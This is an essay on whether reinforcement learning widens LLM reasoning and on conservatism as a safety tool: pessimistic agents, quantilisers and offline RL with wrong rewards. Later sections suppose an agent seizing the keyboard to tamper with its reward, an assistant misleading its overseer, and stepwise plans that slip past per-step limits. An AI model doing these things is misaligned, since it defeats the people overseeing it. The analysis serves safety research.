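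Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning with the *base models* they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

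The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's scores as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. Yue and colleagues tested it on 821 similar problems that they kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the last 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by almost nine points on the training problems but only about one point on new ones. Some of the late loss may therefore come from training too long on the same problems.

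The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues also found that, for two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's written solutions about the same probability per token as its own more likely solutions.

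*Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised scores at every k tested. The small models could therefore have improved, but reinforcement learning did not produce this improvement.

The KL penalty cannot explain the decline in the table, because that experiment did not use one. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made success at 128 attempts much lower. Yue and colleagues suggest the decline occurs because almost any text far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward, so the model learns mainly from the kinds of answer it already tends to give. Training can generate as much new data as developers can pay for, but the model's starting probabilities largely determine what those data contain.

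### Longer training

One reply is that these models did not train for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 method from researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference model grows until it outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, and also restarts the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights.

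*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses the same technique, reports that a KL penalty kept the model's output more varied than DAPO's changes or a higher temperature did. This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty reduced success at large k. The resets may account for the difference, but neither experiment isolates their effect.

ProRL's developers concluded that long training expands what a model can solve. Four of them then helped test this claim more closely. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave trained models and their starting models up to thousands of attempts at each question and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The table shows three of the comparisons.

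| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only starting model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumbered gains in every overall comparison, although the larger models lost very little. Of ProRL's 48 new successes, 39 were outside mathematics. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, that version scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but the starting model scored higher with 1,024 attempts, at 40% compared with 30%.

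Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. Testing the same model twice would therefore show a false gain on about 23% of such questions and a false loss on another 23%. Chance produces gains and losses equally often, so it does not explain why ProRL lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

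Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same problems. Fine-tuning on example solutions did not reduce the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on any of six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning was more accurate with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning solved more questions within 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

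### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model given thousands of attempts can get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of solving a given problem in 256 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and 99.97% in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts, a starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and ProRL solved 83.3%. Random guessing would probably score higher than both. Language models do not guess every number equally often, but a score like this is weak evidence about reasoning unless someone checks the working.

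Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand, looking at AIME problems that each model seldom solved. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems, and from the trained model for four of six. Their programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another AI model to check far more solutions. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised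 them. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training problems were all mathematics questions with whole-number answers.

A reward for correct answers can improve reasoning because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. Sound solutions then make up 53% of those that earn the reward, so training increases their share. Wen and colleagues prove this more generally, assuming that sound reasoning is more likely to succeed and that the answers compared for each question include both right and wrong ones. If a shortcut works just as often as sound reasoning, the reward does not discourage it. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly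 nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions remained flawed.

It is also unclear whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at different points to see whether its answer changed. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks, but more influence on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where it had little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Checking the written steps is therefore a better way to judge ability on some problems than on others.

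### Problems with no success to reinforce

GRPO, the most common training method in these experiments, cannot learn from a problem that the model always fails. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, it gets a score of about 2.6 and the others get −0.4, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right answer.

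Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe this mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model of GRPO, as under a KL penalty, a solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Among correct solutions, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. This could explain some of the lost problems, since the method that disappears on one problem may be the only one that works on another.

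Partial credit is one way to provide a training signal when no attempt fully succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming tasks that the starting model never solved in the attempts it was given. Training first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, which raised the rate of complete success from zero to less than 1%. The reward then switched to complete success only. The success rate hardly changed for about 450 steps, then jumped, and the final model solved nearly every problem in the family. The starting model's chance of success was presumably above zero, even though its measured pass@k was zero.

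Developers can also give a model a few solutions to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, trained it with ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with GRPO alone.

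In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases. At first, half of the training questions came with two worked examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. The starting model solved none of the test problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 5.0%, mostly by teaching it to write valid Q. Training with the examples raised it to 26.3%, even though the model had no examples during testing.

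The teacher's solutions and worked examples bring in outside information, so these two experiments do not show that practice alone is enough. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides better evidence for practice. It found that standard reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that the base model had failed to solve, including some in a test not used in training. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts also raised the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, while training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. The total can therefore fall even while a model learns to solve new problems, because it loses the ability to solve others.

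### Known skills in new combinations

A model can also go beyond its starting point by combining skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and produce tree shapes absent from its training. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and still had trouble with some deep ones.

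In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when problems required a new kind of strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that what reinforcement learning can teach a model depends on its earlier fine-tuning. Models learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five calculations if their fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without any chains of two, they did not improve, even though they could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have.

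Researchers have also looked inside the models for new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable connection to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since the papers examine different things.

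Reliability at each step can decide whether success is possible at all, as in the ten-step task, but much of the disagreement comes from treating reliability and ability as opposites. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct decisions and the starting model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 5 billion attempts, so no practical test would record a success. If training raises the success rate for each decision to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

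A weak KL penalty would allow this change. The difficulty is learning the individual steps, because the complete proof never appears early in training. The model has to practise them on shorter problems or get credit for partial progress.

Most of the experiments above use models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that people can already solve. They show that ordinary reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a small model can solve, and that designers can reduce or reverse this narrowing. They provide little evidence about what the largest models can do after much longer training.

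### The proofs of 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have now done what no person had managed. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI model, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

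The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Alpöge guided the approach, so this was a joint achievement. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

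On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are transformations such as stretching and rotating, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space. The question is whether every bounded operator maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

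These successes are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The analysis therefore does not support the idea that AI does well mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than a general argument.

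Claude, like other language models, started from mostly human text, which contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. Starting from human text therefore does not limit a system to what people have achieved, even on problems that many of the best mathematicians have tried. This goes well beyond the chess models that outplayed the people they imitated by avoiding their occasional blunders.

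It is harder to say whether the proofs contain actions that no human would take. Every line of a Lean proof follows rules that people wrote, but even familiar steps can combine into a construction that nobody has thought of.

The results also do not show how much reinforcement learning added to the starting model. A system with a proof checker can discard failed attempts and keep trying, so it needs only a small chance of success on each attempt. Training, search, computing power and human guidance could all have contributed, and measuring the contribution of each would require comparisons with earlier versions of the model.

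The proofs also do not show what happens when developers remove the KL penalty. Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly, if at all, it penalised Claude for departing from its human-trained starting point. It may have applied a weak penalty throughout training, which would not rule the proofs out.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can check even a proof that no person could have written. Most work has no such test. For example, no program can check whether a business plan is wise or a history book is fair, and people who judge such things disagree.

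In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

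Part of the difference may come from the reward. Rad and colleagues score a checker by the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, its score is 0.6. In their model, training then moves towards correct answers, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If a judge accepts 60% of good essays and 70% of bad but persuasive ones, its score is −0.1, and training makes the essays worse. When they added artificial errors to the rewards for Python programs, accuracy improved or declined as their model predicted.

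The calculation can overstate how well an imperfect checker works because it groups all wrong answers together. A model may learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that the checker nearly always accepts. The checker then becomes less reliable as training continues, even if it was good at the start.

Some researchers have tried using example answers instead of a checker. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that makes a known good answer more probable. On problems with checkable answers, such rewards worked slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. On long, open-ended answers, the most successful version only matched supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, and did so by cutting the reasoning to almost nothing. This reward also requires people to have already written a good answer, so it is a poor guide to anything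 better than that answer.

Abilities learned on checkable problems could still carry over to open-ended ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. But it reports that the reasoning learned this way helped much less with general questions than with verifiable ones.

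Without a checker, success on open-ended tasks is hard to measure as well as to train for. A computer can confirm that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and therefore better than every earlier attempt, without relying on anyone's taste. If a model wrote a better history of the First World War than any historian, experts would need years to agree on that, and some never would. AI may therefore be further ahead on some open-ended tasks than the evidence shows, but developers would also struggle to recognise and reward those achievements.

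## What protection does staying near human behaviour give, and what does it cost in performance?

When no program can check a system's results, the reward it maximises may differ from what its designers want. A system that stays near human behaviour has fewer ways to exploit the difference, because people have already tried most of what it does. The amount of protection and the loss of performance both depend on how the system is kept near human behaviour.

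### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that can ask a human mentor to act in its place. The agent starts with a large set of *world-models*. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, and the agent updates its belief in each as evidence arrives. At every step, the agent does the following:

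1. It keeps the most probable world-models, adding them in order until their combined belief exceeds β. This number, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's pessimism and has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.
2. For each possible policy, it calculates the expected future reward in every model it kept. The lowest figure is the policy's worst-case value.
3. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.
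4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its belief in them, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If that exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so if its highest worst-case value is zero.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or cross a new bridge.

| World-model | Belief | Value of usual route | Value of bridge |
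|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe and saves a lot of time | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The bridge is safe but saves little time | 25% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The bridge collapses | 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

The bridge is worth 0.805 on average, so an ordinary maximiser would cross it. At β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models. The bridge's worst-case value is then 0.7, so the agent also crosses. At β = 0.97, it keeps all three models, so the worst-case value falls to zero and the agent takes the usual route.

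The mentor can help the more cautious agent learn about the bridge. Suppose the agent draws the first world-model and a model of a mentor who crosses. The mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the agent's worst-case value. If the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. If the mentor then crosses safely, the agent's belief in a collapse falls, and it may soon cross on its own.

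Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. They prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold at every β, but neither bounds how long this takes. No such bound is possible in general, because some worlds contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

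### Never the first to cause a disaster

Under the main safety theorem, if β is high enough, the agent is very unlikely, at any point in its lifetime, to cause a given event before the mentor has caused it. The theorem covers any event of bounded complexity, meaning that a program can check, within set limits on time and memory, whether the event has happened.

The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event, no evidence can favour one model over the other. The limit on complexity ensures that the agent's set of models includes the twin, so any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another policy, or lets the mentor act if every policy scores zero.

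If w is the agent's initial belief in the twin, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Suppose designers want this probability to be at least 95%. If the agent starts with 1% belief in the twin, β must be at least 0.9995. If it starts with a belief of one in a billion, β must be at least 0.99999999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can improve the starting beliefs by letting the mentor act alone for a while first.

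The designers need only an upper limit on how complex the event is. They do not need to define it or even be able to recognise it. Cohen explains this in a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), using the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead". But the theorem directly covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Starting a chain of events that probably ends in disaster counts as a separate event, and recognising it may take more computation.

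Similarly, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes very unlikely ever to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided its models can recognise such actions. Like a support constraint, this does not stop the agent from often taking actions that the mentor takes rarely.

Pessimism may also discourage the agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the rewards, and the agent considers two explanations: rewards depend on how satisfied the operator is, or they depend only on which keys someone presses. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard, or at least test whether doing so increases its reward. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from this, because in the worst case rewards depend on the operator's satisfaction, and the operator would be unhappy. Cohen suspects that a much lower β than the theorem requires would be enough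 here, but this argument is informal.

### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter give a simple case in which the agent surpasses its mentor. The two actions are heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so earns 3/4 on average.

The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, because it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor. In the long run, its expected reward from any moment onwards, averaged with less weight on later rewards, must be at least 0.75. Suppose each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. If the agent alternated between tails and heads, starting with tails, this average would be only about 0.74, so it has to choose heads more often.

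The agent needs no new action to do this, since the mentor already chooses heads half the time. It surpasses the mentor just as a learner in the ten-step task surpasses people, by taking the better of two familiar actions more consistently. The theorem does not prove that the agent always chooses heads.

The example also shows a gap in the protection, because the agent can take most of the steps towards an unprecedented event and leave the last one to the mentor. Suppose an observer watches the choices and eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause this, but with the agent it is certain to happen. If β is high and the agent's models can recognise the event, the safety theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the choice that finally convinces the observer.

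### Can the agent be both safe and superhuman?

Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument that the agent would outperform people at complex tasks. An agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal, unlike people, so if performance declines smoothly as pessimism rises, a fairly pessimistic agent should still "modestly exceed a human mentor". Roughly speaking, an agent with β = 0.99 can act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and Cohen and Hutter think people very often overlook such patterns.

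The values of β in the safety examples are much stricter than that. At β = 0.9995, the agent has to assign a pattern a probability of 99.95%. If each observation doubles the odds that a pattern is real, an agent that starts at even odds needs 11 observations to reach that threshold, and 35 to reach β = 0.99999999995. Extra safety may therefore cause only a moderate delay for patterns that the agent can keep observing.

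Pessimism reduces performance much more when actions have unprecedented results. No number of ordinary observations rules out the twin that predicts disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent waits for the mentor to try such an action first. If the mentor never does, the agent may never make a harmless and valuable discovery. As an online learner, it could gather the missing information, but its designers have chosen a rule that stops it.

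Cohen concedes that an agent with a safe β "might never learn to be particularly superhuman". A more pessimistic agent also needs more observations before it starts to act. Nobody could run the agent as described, because it would have to compare every policy across a vast set of world-models. Cohen suggests an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Such approximations might not preserve the safety guarantees.

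In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that preventing extreme, high-impact actions in new situations would be enough to avoid existential catastrophe, a point he considers underrated. He doubts, however, that a method with no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. If β is high enough to give confidence that the agent is safe, the agent might always defer to its mentor. Under the theorem, deferral does eventually become rare, but an agent that deferred for a thousand years first would be no more useful than one that always deferred.

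### Choosing from the top fraction of human actions

A *quantiliser* limits how much more often a system can take an action than people do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

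No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, π₀ is the trusted distribution and π is the quantiliser's policy, then

Σₐ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ π₀(a) · c(a)

At q = 0.1, the expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and at q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never considered. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility.

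In the earlier example, actions A, B and C have measured values of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose C also causes 100 units of harm that its measured value leaves out.

| q | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human behaviour) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.22 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 100 |

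A KL penalty protects less well against rare disasters than a quantiliser does, because it limits only an average over all actions. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats from human behaviour. If people do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the quantiliser does it at most once in 100,000. Another policy within the same KL limit could do it about 20% of the time. Best-of-n sampling is closer to a quantiliser, since picking the best of 10 answers makes each answer at most 10 times as likely.

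MIRI gives the example of a system asked to reduce cancer. One perverse solution is to cause more of another fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. People would almost never do this, so a quantiliser probably would not either, even if its utility function rated the plan highly. For the same reason, the quantiliser is unlikely to build an unrestricted maximiser to do the job.

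The guarantee depends on how often the trusted distribution includes harmful actions. If people often take them, the quantiliser may take them even more often. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. In repeated games, the factors by which each choice raises the risk can multiply. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each of which a person would take 10% of the time. A person would complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately at q = 0.1 could complete it every time if it ranks each of those steps highest.

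Nobody has an established way to train a quantiliser, either. An advocate of risk-averse AI calls this an open problem in the comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Why power and danger rise together

A quantiliser with q near 1 behaves like an ordinary person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. With a smaller q, it becomes more capable because it chooses actions that are rarer under the trusted distribution, but this weakens the guarantee. If a person would find the solution in one attempt out of a billion, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably. Its expected harm could then be a billion times the person's.

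This is a worst case. Selecting harder increases the harm only if harmful actions are more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere. There is reason to expect this for a model of human text. Mild selection might produce the work of a very good biologist, and stronger selection the work of that biologist on the best day of their life. Extreme selection could favour text in the style of a biologist better than any who has lived, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Asking the model to write as an unusually capable person involves a similar trade-off.

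One possible answer is to quantilise over short periods. An assistant watches a person work on a long task and learns what they tend to do. The person regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail, and when. The assistant then ranks the brief manoeuvres the person might have made by the chance of success the person would report at the end of each, carries out one from the top fraction, and returns control.

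The main danger is that the assistant gets a good report by misleading or impairing the person. Suppose the person, left alone, would let this happen in 1% of such periods. If the assistant chooses from the top 20%, the risk rises to at most 5%. Suppose also that choosing this way raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% whenever the report is honest. The overall chance of success is then at least 19%, even if every misleading report means failure.

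The periods need to be short because people attempting hard tasks usually expect to fail eventually, but not soon. The risk of failure over the whole task might be 90%, and five times that is not a useful limit. After a successful manoeuvre, the assistant can start another from a better position. The risks still add up, so each manoeuvre has to gain more than it risks. Ten manoeuvres with a 5% risk each could have up to a 40% chance of misleading the person at least once.

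One objection is that an assistant much better than people at foreseeing consequences could reach a goal they would reject through a series of steps that each look ordinary, as in the five-step plan above. This scheme answers the objection as stated, because the assistant has no long-term goal of its own. It ranks each manoeuvre only by the person's judgement at the end of it, just as the restricted chess engine looks for positions its user considers good. The protection therefore depends heavily on those judgements. The assistant also gives up any strategy that the person would almost never begin.

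### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Offline methods sometimes provide protection that nobody designed. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in existing datasets with wrong ones and trained about 16,000 policies. The wrong rewards were zero everywhere, random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed, so that good behaviour earned the least.

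Their tasks included three simulated robots from D4RL: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called the half-cheetah. The hopper and walker have to move forward without falling, while the half-cheetah's attempts always last 1,000 steps. The table shows scores for ATAC, which is guaranteed to do no worse than the demonstrators if its assumptions hold. An expert scores about 100.

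| Data | Recorded behaviour | Clone | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, varied skill | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium skill | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
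| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. The trained policies were also safer than the recorded behaviour. The recorded hopper stayed upright for 457 steps on average, while the policy trained on the true reward lasted 808 and the one trained on the reversed reward lasted about 998.

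Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic learner treats anything outside its data as very bad, so it avoids situations the data don't cover. For the wrong-reward tests, the researchers had removed the moments when the hopper or walker fell, so these policies could stay within the data only by staying upright. In the medium-skill hopper data, the hopper travelled furthest in the longest attempts, so a policy that kept going scored well whatever reward it was trained on.

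This differs from copying people one step at a time. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. Recordings stop early if the player touches the lava, while a player who reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A clone repeats recorded moves and often fails. A learner with a 1/√n penalty looks further ahead, avoids paths where the recordings end early, and reaches the key under any of the three wrong rewards.

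Some robot-arm tasks gave similar results. In peg insertion, a behaviour-cloned policy succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with the reversed reward 92%. Successful attempts in these data ended with a marker that let the learner treat the goal as a place to stay forever, while failed attempts timed out.

The effect depends on the method. CQL scored 81.4 on the medium-skill walker data with the true reward, but only 2.0 with zero reward and 1.2 with random rewards. The researchers also tuned the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by testing policies in the simulator and choosing the best by true score. This gave the learners some indirect help from the true reward, which a designer without a simulator could not provide.

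In a separate test of safety, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated robots and vehicles and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16 tasks, counting one right at the limit. The best specialised safety method for each task stayed within it on seven, even though those methods used the full data and knew which steps were unsafe. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

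### When the data outweigh the reward

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well with a wrong reward if two conditions hold. The data must cover the best policy, and policies that stay within the data and do well by the wrong reward must also do well by the true one. The second condition holds if an optimal policy produced the data, because staying within the data then means acting optimally. It can also hold for data from poor demonstrators if the worst attempts end early. Safety alone requires only that the data contain no unsafe states and that some policy can remain within the states they cover.

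The half-cheetah data do not meet the second condition. The robot's attempts all last equally long, so even a policy that runs badly can stay within the data. With the wrong rewards, the learner performed about as well as the clone when trained on medium-skill data, but much worse when trained on the mixture of medium and expert data, because it could stay within the data by copying the weaker attempts.

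Broader data raise the best performance a learner can reach but weaken the protection against a wrong reward. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on the varied hopper data and 84.8 on the medium-skill data. With the reversed reward, it scored 48.1 on the varied data and 91.5 on the medium-skill data. Narrow data from safe behaviour are therefore a better choice when designers do not trust their reward.

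The survival instinct also weakens the influence of a correct reward. If the data are skewed towards behaviour the designers do not want, a pessimistic learner may keep to it even when the reward penalises it. Li and colleagues warn that this could preserve racial or gender bias in human records, and that relabelling the data with a better reward would not easily remove it. For example, if past lenders almost never approved loans in certain neighbourhoods, the learner has few examples of how such loans turn out. It may keep refusing them even if its reward depends only on repayment, unless the designers collect data on people who received them.

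## When does a penalty towards a learned model of humans fail to protect?

A quantiliser's guarantee depends on how often people actually take harmful actions. Designers seldom know this, so in practice they compare the system with a model trained to imitate people. The reference model for a language model is one such imitator, and its probabilities for rare behaviour are largely guesses. A KL penalty towards the reference model can fail if the system can exploit errors in the reward without moving far from that model, or if the model gives too much probability to things people would never do.

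### How far is too far?

*Overoptimisation* means raising a measured reward until the true objective gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score was close to

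Best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

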